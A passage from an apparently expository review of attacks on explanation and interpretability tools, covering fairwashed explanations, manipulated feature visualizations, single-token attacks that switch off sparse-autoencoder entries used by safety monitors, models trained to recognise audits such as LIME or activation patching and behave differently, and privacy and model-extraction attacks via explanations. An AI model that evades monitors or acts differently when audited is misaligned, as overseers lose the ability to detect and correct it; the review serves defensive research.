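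A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful to that model. The bank could commit to its two-rule loan model, run LIME correctly, and give the woman from the district a valid proof for an explanation in which her address had practically no influence. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. They point to proofs of training, which a bank would use to show that it also trained the model by an agreed procedure, without a hidden penalty on the explanations.

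A simpler proof might serve her better. She could ask what the bank would have decided if she had lived outside the district, and the bank could prove what the committed model outputs for that one case. Someone with her income and a different address is a realistic applicant, so the two-rule model would apply its real rule and approve her. This also requires running the model once instead of 300 times. She would have to think of the right question, but if she did, the answer would expose the discrimination that the proven LIME explanation hides.

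### Access to the model's parameters

An auditor with the model's parameters can compute explanations herself. She chooses the method, the settings and the comparison applicant, and she can run as many queries as she likes without the provider watching. She can also use methods that require the parameters, such as tangent-space projection, which discards the directions in which real data never vary. If the provider has simply added a detector for LIME queries to a biased model, she may find it by reading the code.

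She first has to check that the model she received is the one the bank uses, since a bank could hand over a harmless model and keep using another. A commitment solves this problem too, if the bank also proves that its daily decisions come from the committed model. She can then check the parameters she received against the published string.

Computing the explanation independently does not remove a deception built into the model's parameters. Anders and colleagues trained networks whose gradient explanations display the number 42, and any auditor who computed the gradient correctly would see it. A backdoored model looks normal to an auditor until she happens to find the trigger. The model by Slack and colleagues that favors one group also looks normal, because its advice to that group becomes easier to follow only after someone adds the secret adjustment to the applicant's record.

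A recipient can test whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour by disturbing pixels in the order of importance the explanation gives, as Heo and colleagues did. An explanation that does worse than chance at finding important pixels is suspicious even without the original network for comparison, so an auditor could run this test using only queries to the model. However, disturbed pictures are unrealistic, and a provider who expects the test could train the model to react to them differently.

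Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an independent auditor with much better access, possibly including to the training data. Popoola and Sheppard agree that inspecting a model's parameters and training data gives stronger guarantees than examining its explanations from outside. But they warn that even this can't fully settle whether a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what. An auditor who finds a model using a protected feature has proved that it does, but a thorough search that finds nothing mostly just narrows down where the model could still be using one.

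### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed avoiding the problem by making high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. These models need no separate explanation, so there is none to falsify. Popoola and Sheppard count this approach among the main remedies. They also recommend concept bottleneck models, networks that predict named concepts and base their decisions on those concepts, though attackers can target these models as well.

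On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues' logistic regression was only two percentage points less accurate than their boosted tree. The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, but this loss is small in return for an explanation the recipient can trust.

The fairwashing experiments also give evidence for simple models, although that was not their purpose. If a stand-in agrees with a complex model on 92% of cases, their accuracies across all the cases can differ by at most 8 percentage points. Replacing the complex models with the fairwashed formulas that Aïvodji and colleagues found would therefore lower accuracy by at most about 4 points on the marketing data, 8 on income, 10 on credit default and 19 on COMPAS. The true losses are probably well below these limits, because the complex model is sometimes the one that is wrong when the two disagree. On COMPAS,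 the complex model was right only about 68% of the time. If that also held for the cases where the two disagree, using the formula would lower accuracy by about 7 points.

A bank that defends its model by citing a simple formula that closely matches the model's outputs has more or less conceded that the formula could replace the model. If the bank used the formula to make its decisions, the explanation would be true, and in these experiments the decisions would be at most half as unfair.

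A readable model also makes lies much easier to catch. An applicant can apply the published rules to her own record, and if the result differs from the bank's decision, the bank did not follow those rules. If the bank secretly uses another model that agrees with the published rules in 95% of cases, each applicant who checks has a 5% chance of finding a mismatch. If 90 applicants check, there is a 99% chance that at least one will find one. Today the bank can dismiss a mismatch as the normal error of an approximation. It could not do so if the law required it to decide by the published rules.

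A person can read a model and still misunderstand it. The disguised credit model from the fairwashing experiments is a plain weighted sum of three features, yet most people who read its weights would conclude that gender hardly matters. A rule against redundant features would stop this trick. Regulators would also have to decide whether a bank may use a feature such as the district at all, but they would at least know that the bank was using it.

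The proposal suits loans, bail and insurance, where each case is a set of meaningful features. It is much less useful for photographs, because nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a cancerous mole. Hospitals will keep using neural networks for such tasks, and their doctors will need some way to inspect those networks.

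## Whether tools that read a network's insides can be trusted under attack

A hospital can't replace its skin-cancer network with a short list of rules, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are even less likely to manage it. Many researchers instead try to read the network's internal activations. The first claim extends to their tools if an attacker can make them give false readings of a network whose outputs look normal.

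Unlike the rejected loan applicant, who never sees the bank's model, people who study a language model's activations usually have its parameters, also called weights, often because they trained it themselves. A developer who inspects her own model doesn't have to worry about a dishonest provider, but she still has to consider users who write misleading prompts and suppliers who deliver tampered models. The model itself could also develop internal states that defeat a monitor. A regulator or customer who inspects a provider's model also has to consider that the provider may be dishonest.

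### Synthetic pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualization starts with random noise and changes it step by step to increase the activation of one unit in the network. If the final picture shows feathers, researchers conclude that the unit detects feathers. The intermediate pictures look nothing like photographs, so an attacker can change the result without changing how the network handles photographs.

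Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this by adding a small circuit to an image classifier called Inception-V1. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that detects feathers and $D$ that of a unit that detects donuts. A small extra classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a synthetic picture. With a large constant $k$, the new unit's activation is in effect

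$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

For a photograph, the $D$ term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the unit responds to feathers. During visualization, the $F$ term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the picture shows a donut. The two-rule loan model that fools LIME works the same way.

The extra classifier classified 99.49% of its test inputs correctly. Adding such a circuit to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The researchers could make the visualizations show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

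They also found a method that doesn't need the extra classifier. Visualization usually activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In a ResNet-50 network, they added units that stay at zero for every training photograph and switch on only at these extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

Someone who reads the network's wiring can spot such additions easily, as Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. Their own attack adds nothing and only retrains the existing weights. The attacker picks a target picture $q^t$ and trains the network so that, on the way from the usual starting noise to the target, the unit's activation rises towards the target with the gradient

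$$\gamma\,(q^t - q)$$

at each picture $q$. With step size $\epsilon$, every step of the visualization then covers a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is a tenth, 50 steps leave about 0.5% of the original distance. A penalty keeps the activations on real photographs close to what they were. The proof covers only plain climbing, but in experiments the attack also worked when the visualization procedure randomly shifted and rotated the picture between steps, as is common.

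In one of these experiments, the attacked unit in a ResNet-50 detected wolf spiders, and the target image showed a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualization showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but did not reproduce the whole target. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. Larger networks were generally easier to manipulate. Among 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy and the widest lost between 2 and 5.

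Bareeva and colleagues also built a case in which an attacker would have a reason to manipulate the visualization. They trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then altered the visualization of its internal signal for assault rifles to resemble a penguin. After the alteration, the detector still let every assault rifle through and caught 98% of the other weapons. An auditor who traced the "harmless" verdict to this signal and relied on the visualization to interpret it would conclude that the detector classifies penguins as harmless.

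These attacks change the explanation while leaving the predictions nearly the same, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change. They therefore satisfy two premises of the first claim.

### What the most activating picture leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can guarantee very little even when it finds the true maximum. They suppose a user knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The user must then predict the unit's activation for a new input.

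Suppose inputs differ only in a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a unit's activation rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. One unit's activation reaches 0.9 at $x = 0.1$ and rises slowly after that. Another's reaches only 0.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then rises quickly. Both units have the same visualization, but at $x = 0.5$ their activations are about 0.94 and 0.06. A user who guesses 0.5 is off by 0.44 for either unit, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

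The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any method of interpreting visualizations, there are networks whose activations a user can predict no better than by always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation. She can't even reliably tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the lowest or the highest. This is true even if she knows that the activation never falls as the inputs increase. Visualization is fully reliable for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, but these are simple enough to understand without it.

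Like the theorem on attributions, which Bilodeau also worked on, this one shows that the guarantee fails in the worst case. Typical units may be easier to understand, but an auditor who suspects the provider has reason to plan for the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real pictures alongside them.

Real photographs expose the attack on the weapon detector. Bareeva and colleagues sorted test photographs by how strongly they activated the manipulated signal. About 91 of the top 100 were the same as before the attack, and none showed the kind of penguin in the visualization. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 of the top 100 were the same, although a Dalmatian now ranked first. An auditor doesn't need the original network for this check, because she can see that the top photographs show rifles. However,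 Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which Nanfack and others manipulated the ranking of real photographs too.

### Errors that nobody planned

Real examples can also mislead people when nobody has tampered with anything. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly.

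The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels had nothing to do with either subject. A researcher with only one of these collections would have been confident in an interpretation that another contradicted.

This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for individual neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Across the four collections in the study, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Randomly weighted combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful.

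Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same collection have similar activations, and within a collection, sentences on the same topic lie close together. The top ten sentences for almost any combination of neurons therefore tend to lie close together and resemble each other, whatever the combination measures. The remedy is to repeat the test on several collections.

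Feature visualization can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. In an unaltered Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by a visualization of a class, such as "cat", with those caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the cat visualization were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. The network therefore processes the visualization differently from a real cat picture through most of its layers.

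More data or a better method can correct such errors, because they don't adapt to the test. But an attacker who knows which collections the auditor will use can train the model to look consistent on all of them. A tool that gives sound results on a model nobody has tampered with may therefore still fail on one that an attacker has altered, so each kind of error needs its own test.

### Sparse autoencoders and a single changed token

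Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model turns the text into a list of activations $h$. A sparse autoencoder converts this into a much longer list $z$, from which it then tries to rebuild $h$:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets nearly all entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label, such as "weapons". A safety team could then flag any prompt that activates this entry, without waiting for the model's output.

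Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an attacker with full access to the model and the autoencoder could change such readings by replacing or adding a single token. They used published autoencoders for three open models: the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The texts came from four datasets, and most were 5 to 30 tokens long. In one dataset, the researchers paired each harmful instruction with an unrelated harmless prompt and tried to make the instruction's reading resemble the prompt's.

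The main results are for the larger Gemma model and an autoencoder with about 131,000 entries. When the attacker only wanted to change the reading as much as possible, the altered text shared 20% to 30% of its most active entries with the original. When the attacker tried to make the reading resemble that of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap between the two. The attacker could also switch more than 60% of individually selected entries on or off. The rate was about 90% for switching entries off, which is what someone hiding from a monitor would want to do.

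These figures are averages over every position where the token could go. A real attacker would choose the best position, so the figures probably understate the danger. The attack consistently failed only at activating the entries that were least active for the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these entries are dead, meaning that no text can activate them.

A single token can also change what a text means. If "never" replaces "always", the autoencoder's reading should change. Li and colleagues assume that small edits change meaning only slightly, which is often but not always true. To check, they trained probes on the language model's own activations to detect broad concepts, such as whether a prompt is harmful. After the attack, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, so the broad meaning was still present in the model's activations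 even though the autoencoder's reading had changed.

The attacks were aimed at the autoencoders, so they don't show that probes are safe. An attacker who targeted a probe might do much better against it. The probes also detected only broad concepts, so some of the finer changes in the readings may have been correct.

The researchers also had another language model replace single words with synonyms. This reduced the overlap between the readings by about 30%, even without any intent to disturb them, but never switched any of the selected entries on or off. Ordinary rewording therefore makes the overall reading less reliable, while changing a chosen entry seems to take a deliberate attack. Autoencoders for image models also have errors that don't come from attacks. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared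 these autoencoders' entries with concepts that people had annotated, and found that making the autoencoder larger can worsen the match.

Li and colleagues do not want their results read as a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and suggest using the attacks to find and filter out unreliable entries. In a later paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted autoencoders into running language models, so that the later layers received the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ instead of the originals. This made the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the entries' labels are any more trustworthy under attack.

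### Models that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds part of the explanation into the prediction. In a model that identifies birds, one network takes a picture and assigns each named concept, such as "curved beak", a value between 0 and 1. A final classifier then picks the species from these values alone. If the classifier is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed, and the provider can't show one set of concepts while the classifier uses another.

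Readable concepts also give an attacker something to aim at. Suppose "hawk" leads "crane" by a score of 1, and the two species' weights differ by 1 on each of four concepts. Shifting each concept by 0.25 in the right direction closes the gap. In general, the shortest change that closes a lead of $m$ has length

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{m}{\|w_{\text{crane}} - w_{\text{hawk}}\|}$$

which in this example is 1/2.

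*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) applied this calculation to a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species. For the ordinary model, a change of length 0.46 was enough on average. The paper's defence, SPECTRA, rewards larger distances during training. According to the paper's summary, it raised the necessary change to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

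These two figures come from different versions of the model. The version with a distance of 4,250 had an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 72.2% for the undefended model. The version that kept its accuracy at 70.2% had a distance of 14.3.

The larger distance, 4,250, also cannot be the smallest change that would fool the model. All 312 concept values lie between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If changing a picture's label took a distance of 4,250, every picture would have to get the same label, and a model like that could not reach 61.6% accuracy on 15 species.

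Another limitation is that these distances refer to the concept values, which an outside attacker can change only by altering the picture. Sridhar proves that the picture must change by at least the change in the concepts divided by $L$, the fastest rate at which the concept values can respond to the picture. Deep networks can be very sensitive, which makes $L$ large and this guaranteed minimum small. The evidence from actual pictures includes two albatross photographs on which attacks fooled the ordinary model but not the defended one.

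Other studies support the general point that concept layers are open to attack. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) described attacks that alter the input to erase or introduce concepts, and a defence based on adversarial training. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found that concept bottlenecks resisted geometric changes to the input better than standard models but were more vulnerable to changes in the concepts.

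Built-in interpretability therefore does not protect against altered inputs. If an attacker alters a photograph of a hawk so that the network detects a straight beak, the classifier picks the wrong species and the explanation supports the mistake, as in a joint attack. But a birdwatcher who sees "straight beak" next to the photograph can tell that something is wrong, which she could not tell from a saliency map that only highlighted the beak.

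None of this is evidence against Rudin's points tables for loans, because their inputs are recorded facts such as income, not a network's predictions from a picture. The weak part of a concept bottleneck is the network that supplies the concepts, because nobody can read that network directly.

### Changing an internal state and watching the output

Researchers who study internal activations have a reply to all this. They don't have to believe a picture or a label, because they can change the internal state it describes and see whether the output changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the usual method, activation patching, with an example about landmarks:

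1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. An attribution alone doesn't provide such a test. A recipient can alter parts of the input in the order the attribution ranks them, as Heo and colleagues did with pixels, but she can't directly alter the steps between input and output.

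A causal test can show an auditor whether an internal signal influences the output, but not what the signal means. If she suppressed the disguised signal in the weapon detector, assault rifles might stop passing as harmless. But she would see this only if she tested pictures of rifles, and to do that she must already suspect that rifles are involved. If she tested only the detector's general behaviour, she would confirm that a signal she believes to be about penguins pushes the verdict towards "harmless", as she would expect.

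Even the evidence about influence can be misleading when researchers change only part of a component. They often look for a single direction $v$ in the activations that carries a concept, and replace only the part of the activations along it. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations for the two texts and $v$ has length one, the patched version is

$$a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

Suppose a component has two activations. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second, $h_2$, could push the answer towards "Paris", but it is 0 for both texts. So the component plays no part in the model's choice between Paris and Rome. Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the Colosseum's activations from (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Because $h_2$ is now 1, the answer may change to "Paris". A researcher who saw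 this change would conclude that she had found where the model keeps the landmark's location, but her intervention created a signal that the model never uses for these texts.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in real language models, both in a task about names in a sentence and in factual recall. Replacing the whole component avoids the effect in the example, because the Colosseum's activations then become (1, 0) and $h_2$ stays at zero. But whole-component tests can make the opposite error and miss a component that matters, because other parts of the model sometimes take over when that component stops working normally, and the output hardly changes.

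Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Makelov and colleagues still consider patching useful. For the task with names, they found a direction that did carry the relevant information, and they confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism rather than relying only on the change in output.

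This dispute concerns honest models. A provider who expects an audit by patching could try to train the model to behave differently when its activations look unnatural, as Slack and colleagues trained theirs to recognise LIME's artificial applicants. Neither text in the example produces the patched state (0, 1), so a model might be able to recognise it. Whether such training would work in a large model is an open question, but the auditor could make it harder by swapping in whole components from real texts similar to the one she is testing.

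Causal tests thus have a real advantage over attributions, which is greatest when the tester has the weights, chooses the texts herself and replaces whole components. But they don't settle whether internal tools are good enough for safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

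The tests are also better suited to auditing a model before release than to monitoring it in use. A developer doing an audit can spend weeks on interventions, but a monitor that scans every incoming prompt has to rely on labels that someone checked earlier on other texts. The single-token attacks show how easily an altered text can make those labels wrong.

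## What a truthful explanation gives away to an attacker

The second claim is that tools built to make models trustworthy are dual-use, meaning they can also be used for harm. People can misuse such a tool in three ways. They can use it to deceive the people who receive its output, as a provider does when it fairwashes a model. They can learn from it how to attack the model or the people whose data trained it. Or they can use what it finds to alter the model, for example to remove a safeguard.

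The bank is now the victim, and anyone who receives an explanation may be the attacker. Defences against forged explanations don't help the bank, because an attacker who wants to learn something from an explanation needs it to be true.

### Copying a model from its gradients

A company may want to keep its model secret because competitors would use it or applicants would learn to game it. A copy of the model also lets an attacker prepare adversarial examples in private and later use them on the original.

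Suppose the bank's website returned a score and a gradient for any record. The woman from the district submits her own record, (4, 1), and receives the score −1 and the gradient (1, −2). The gradient consists of the model's two weights. The constant is whatever the weights leave unexplained, −1 − (4 − 2) = −3, so she now has the whole model. For any linear model,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \nabla f(x) = w, \qquad b = f(x) - w \cdot x$$

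With 100 features, the model has 101 parameters, and an attacker can recover all of them from one query that returns the prediction and the gradient. If each query returns only the prediction, it gives him one equation in 101 unknowns, so he needs 101 queries.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units:

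$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each unit is off on one side of a flat boundary and on at the other side, and between boundaries the gradient is constant. The attack uses this in four steps:

1. Pick a random straight line through the space of inputs and find two points on it with different gradients.
2. Halve the distance between them repeatedly until only one boundary separates them.
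3. Subtract one gradient from the other. Only one unit has switched, so the difference is that unit's weights, $w_iA_i$, except that the sign may be wrong.
4. Repeat this for every unit, then use $2h$ further predictions to work out the signs.

Milli and colleagues proved that this recovers the network with high probability using on the order of $h \log h$ queries, regardless of the number of features. The proof requires that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units', so the network can't have more units than features.

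A network with 1,000 features and 50 units has 50,050 parameters. A query that returns a score and its gradient gives an attacker 1,001 numbers, so by simple counting he needs at least 50 queries to copy the network. If each query returns only the score, he needs about 50,000. He can also run the same attack without explanations by changing one feature at a time and estimating the gradient from the scores. The gradient therefore gives him no information that he couldn't get from enough exact scores, but it reduces the number of queries he needs by a factor of roughly the number of features.

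For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a new network to match the target's outputs and gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For the same type of network on CIFAR-10, the numbers were 100 and 10,000. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of only about ten. Replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad gave practically no protection. The attack on the MNIST network also worked without pictures of digits. A copy trained on 10 queries of random noise with gradients was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for 10,000 such queries without gradients.

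These figures measure how often the copy classifies the pictures correctly, which differs slightly from how often it agrees with the original. Copying can also still take many queries. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, Miura and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier without using any real pictures. Gradients cut the number of queries needed for an 81% accurate copy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which a provider may still notice.

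### Copying a model from its advice

Banks are unlikely to send gradients to their customers. They are more likely to send counterfactual explanations, which help an attacker copy the model because they show where its decision changes.

The bank tells the woman from the district that she would have got her loan with an income of 50,000 euros. It tells a man outside the district, who earns 20,000, that he would have needed 30,000. If the two compare notes and assume that the model is linear, these two points determine the line between approval and rejection, $x_1 - 2x_2 - 3 = 0$. They can then predict every decision the bank will make.

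In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied small neural networks that predicted income from census data, reoffending from the COMPAS data, and default on credit cards. The attacker submitted records, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a new network on both. The copies agreed with the originals on 90% to 98% of test records after 250 queries, and on 92% to 99% after 1,000. Knowing the original's design hardly helped. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the census data and made up records at random, the copy agreed with the original on about 85% of test records after 1,000 queries.

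For comparison, they trained copies on decisions alone. With 8,059 census records, such a copy agreed with the original only 81% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the counterfactuals help, since a better-trained copy would likely have narrowed the gap. The weaker copy predicted people's incomes correctly 76% of the time. Always answering "50,000 dollars or less" would do about as well, because roughly three quarters of the people in the data earn no more than that. On COMPAS, agreement rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker just tried other network designs.

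An attacker can sometimes copy a simple model exactly. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that recovers whole decision trees from counterfactuals, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) does the same for linear classifiers with few queries. Both attacks assume the provider returns the best possible counterfactual for each query.

### Finding out who was in the training data

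In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain illness, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that she had the illness.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used the size of the gradient to guess whether a record was in the training data. Training makes a model confident about the records it learns from, and when a model is confident, small changes to the input barely change its output. For example, if a model turns a linear score into a probability $p$, the gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. This is about $0.01w$ at $p = 0.99$ and $0.24w$ at $p = 0.6$. The attacker therefore measures how widely the numbers in an explanation vary, and guesses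 that the record was in the training data if they vary little.

The attack needs a model that has memorised its training data. It beat random guessing on records of shoppers and of Texas hospital stays, where the models correctly classified nearly all their training records but only 75% and 52% of new ones, respectively. It failed on census records and on another hospital dataset, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records. It also failed on photographs, because gradients differ too much from one picture to the next. Integrated Gradients and LRP leaked somewhat less than the plain gradient.

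An attacker who combined the explanation with his other information did no better than he did with the best single source alone. The explanation is therefore most dangerous when the provider reveals only its decision, without a probability.

Attacks using LIME or SmoothGrad explanations did no better than a coin toss. For LIME this is weak evidence, because the tests used models trained on only 1,000 records, and on the shopping data even the plain gradient attack failed at that size. Later attacks did better against such methods. Oksuz and colleagues report on one by Liu and colleagues, which uses an explanation to decide which parts of a picture to alter. When set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 pictures from outside the training data, it identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training pictures with each of seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. However, a version without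 explanations also did considerably better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

### Explanations that show other people's records

Some methods explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. The explanation itself then contains someone's data, so an attacker doesn't have to infer it. A training record also tends to have a strong influence on its own prediction, so a person who submits one often gets it back in the explanation.

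Shokri and colleagues tested this on simple classifiers, each trained on about 2,000 records. The table shows the share of training records whose explanations included the record itself.

| Data | Explanation shows one record | Explanation shows five records |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% |
| Census | 10% | 21% |

Unusual people were often more exposed. With five records shown, the share exposed was 100% for patients under ten, and 70% for Asian American patients compared with 62% for white patients. In the census data, it was 40% for people of Asian or Pacific Islander origin and 21% for white people. There were exceptions, such as Black people in the census data, at 16%. Some groups were also tiny. Children under ten, for example, made up 0.2% of the patients, or about four in 2,000. Still, explanations are supposed to protect minorities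 from biased models, and these results show that they can also expose those minorities' records.

An attacker can go on to collect training records he didn't have. Shokri and colleagues wrote a procedure that searches for inputs on which the records already found have no influence, so each new query reveals another record. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records in the picture dataset, which has 2,048 features, but only 4% to 5% of the hospital and census records, which have far fewer features.

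### Reading a person's data from her explanation

An explanation can also give away the person it was written for. SHAP gave the rejected applicant −1 for income and −2 for the district, compared with an applicant from outside the district who earned 50,000 euros. In a linear model, each of these numbers is the feature's weight times the applicant's difference from the comparison value, so anyone who knows the weights can work backwards:

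$$x_i = x'_i + \frac{\text{SHAP}_i}{w_i}$$

Her income is 5 + (−1)/1 = 4, or 40,000 euros, and her district value is 0 + (−2)/(−2) = 1. If she posts only the two SHAP values in an online forum to ask for advice, she reveals her salary and roughly where she lives.

For more complicated models, the attacker has to learn this relationship from their own queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues did this on commercial services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. Removing a sensitive feature from the explanation does not always protect it, because explanations of correlated features can still reveal it.

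### Guiding an attack on the model

Security analysts use explanations to see which features a malware detector relies on, and attackers can do the same. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2020) found that explanation methods can help an attacker plant an effective backdoor in such a detector through its training data. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* observes that users and adversaries use explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions, and finds that security researchers sometimes design explanations for analysts that attackers can also access.

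### What protection costs

The strongest protection for training data is differential privacy. A randomised procedure $M$ has this property if its results are almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone was in the data can end up at most 73% sure if $\epsilon$ is 1, and at most 52.5% sure if it is 0.1. Developers achieve this privacy by adding random noise, either during training or to the finished explanation.

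Researchers disagree about how adding noise during training to protect privacy affects explanations. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that explanations stayed about as faithful, although the models became less accurate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a study that found explanations deteriorated severely across many types of model and data. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that explanations of a privately trained model can't substitute for those of the ordinary model.

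Part of this disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. Private training produces a different model, so a faithful explanation of it should differ from an explanation of the original. That difference doesn't harm a rejected applicant if the private model is the one that rejected her. The privacy technique and its settings also matter. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), explanations of a classifier for news articles scored 0.77 on average without privacy and between 0.31 and 0.83 with it.

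Adding noise to an explanation doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it makes the explanation worse. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) tested noisy counterfactuals as a defence against copying. With a little noise in the model, a measure of how unrealistic the counterfactuals were rose from 0.36 to 3.29 as noise in the explanations increased. *HXAI* (2026), a system for explaining energy use, produced explanations close to the noise-free ones on two of three datasets only as $\epsilon$ grew, which weakened the privacy guarantee.

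A provider can also make explanations coarser. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) clipped extreme attributions, set very small ones to zero and then added noise. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, they searched for settings that leaked less. They report that, across 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their utility on average.

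Neither figure is as good as it looks. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured utility by stability, not faithfulness. Their attacker already had some of the training pictures and practised telling them apart from outside pictures that came from a different source, so the attacker may partly have learned to recognise the source. When both sets came from the same source, the attacker identified at most about 0.5% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the outside ones. The researchers acknowledge that the defence has no mathematical guarantee.

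Limits on the number of queries don't affect the quality of an explanation. But one query is enough to copy a linear model from its gradient. Aïvodji and colleagues needed only a few hundred ordinary-looking queries, which an attacker can spread over several accounts. A strict limit also blocks auditors, who may need thousands of queries to run LIME once or to find a contradiction.

### Secrecy against the power to check

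The two applicants who worked out the bank's model also discovered that it requires residents of the district to earn 20,000 euros more. They could only have learned this by learning something about the model that the bank would like to keep secret. If the bank had told them only that their incomes were too low, it would have protected its model and hidden the discrimination.

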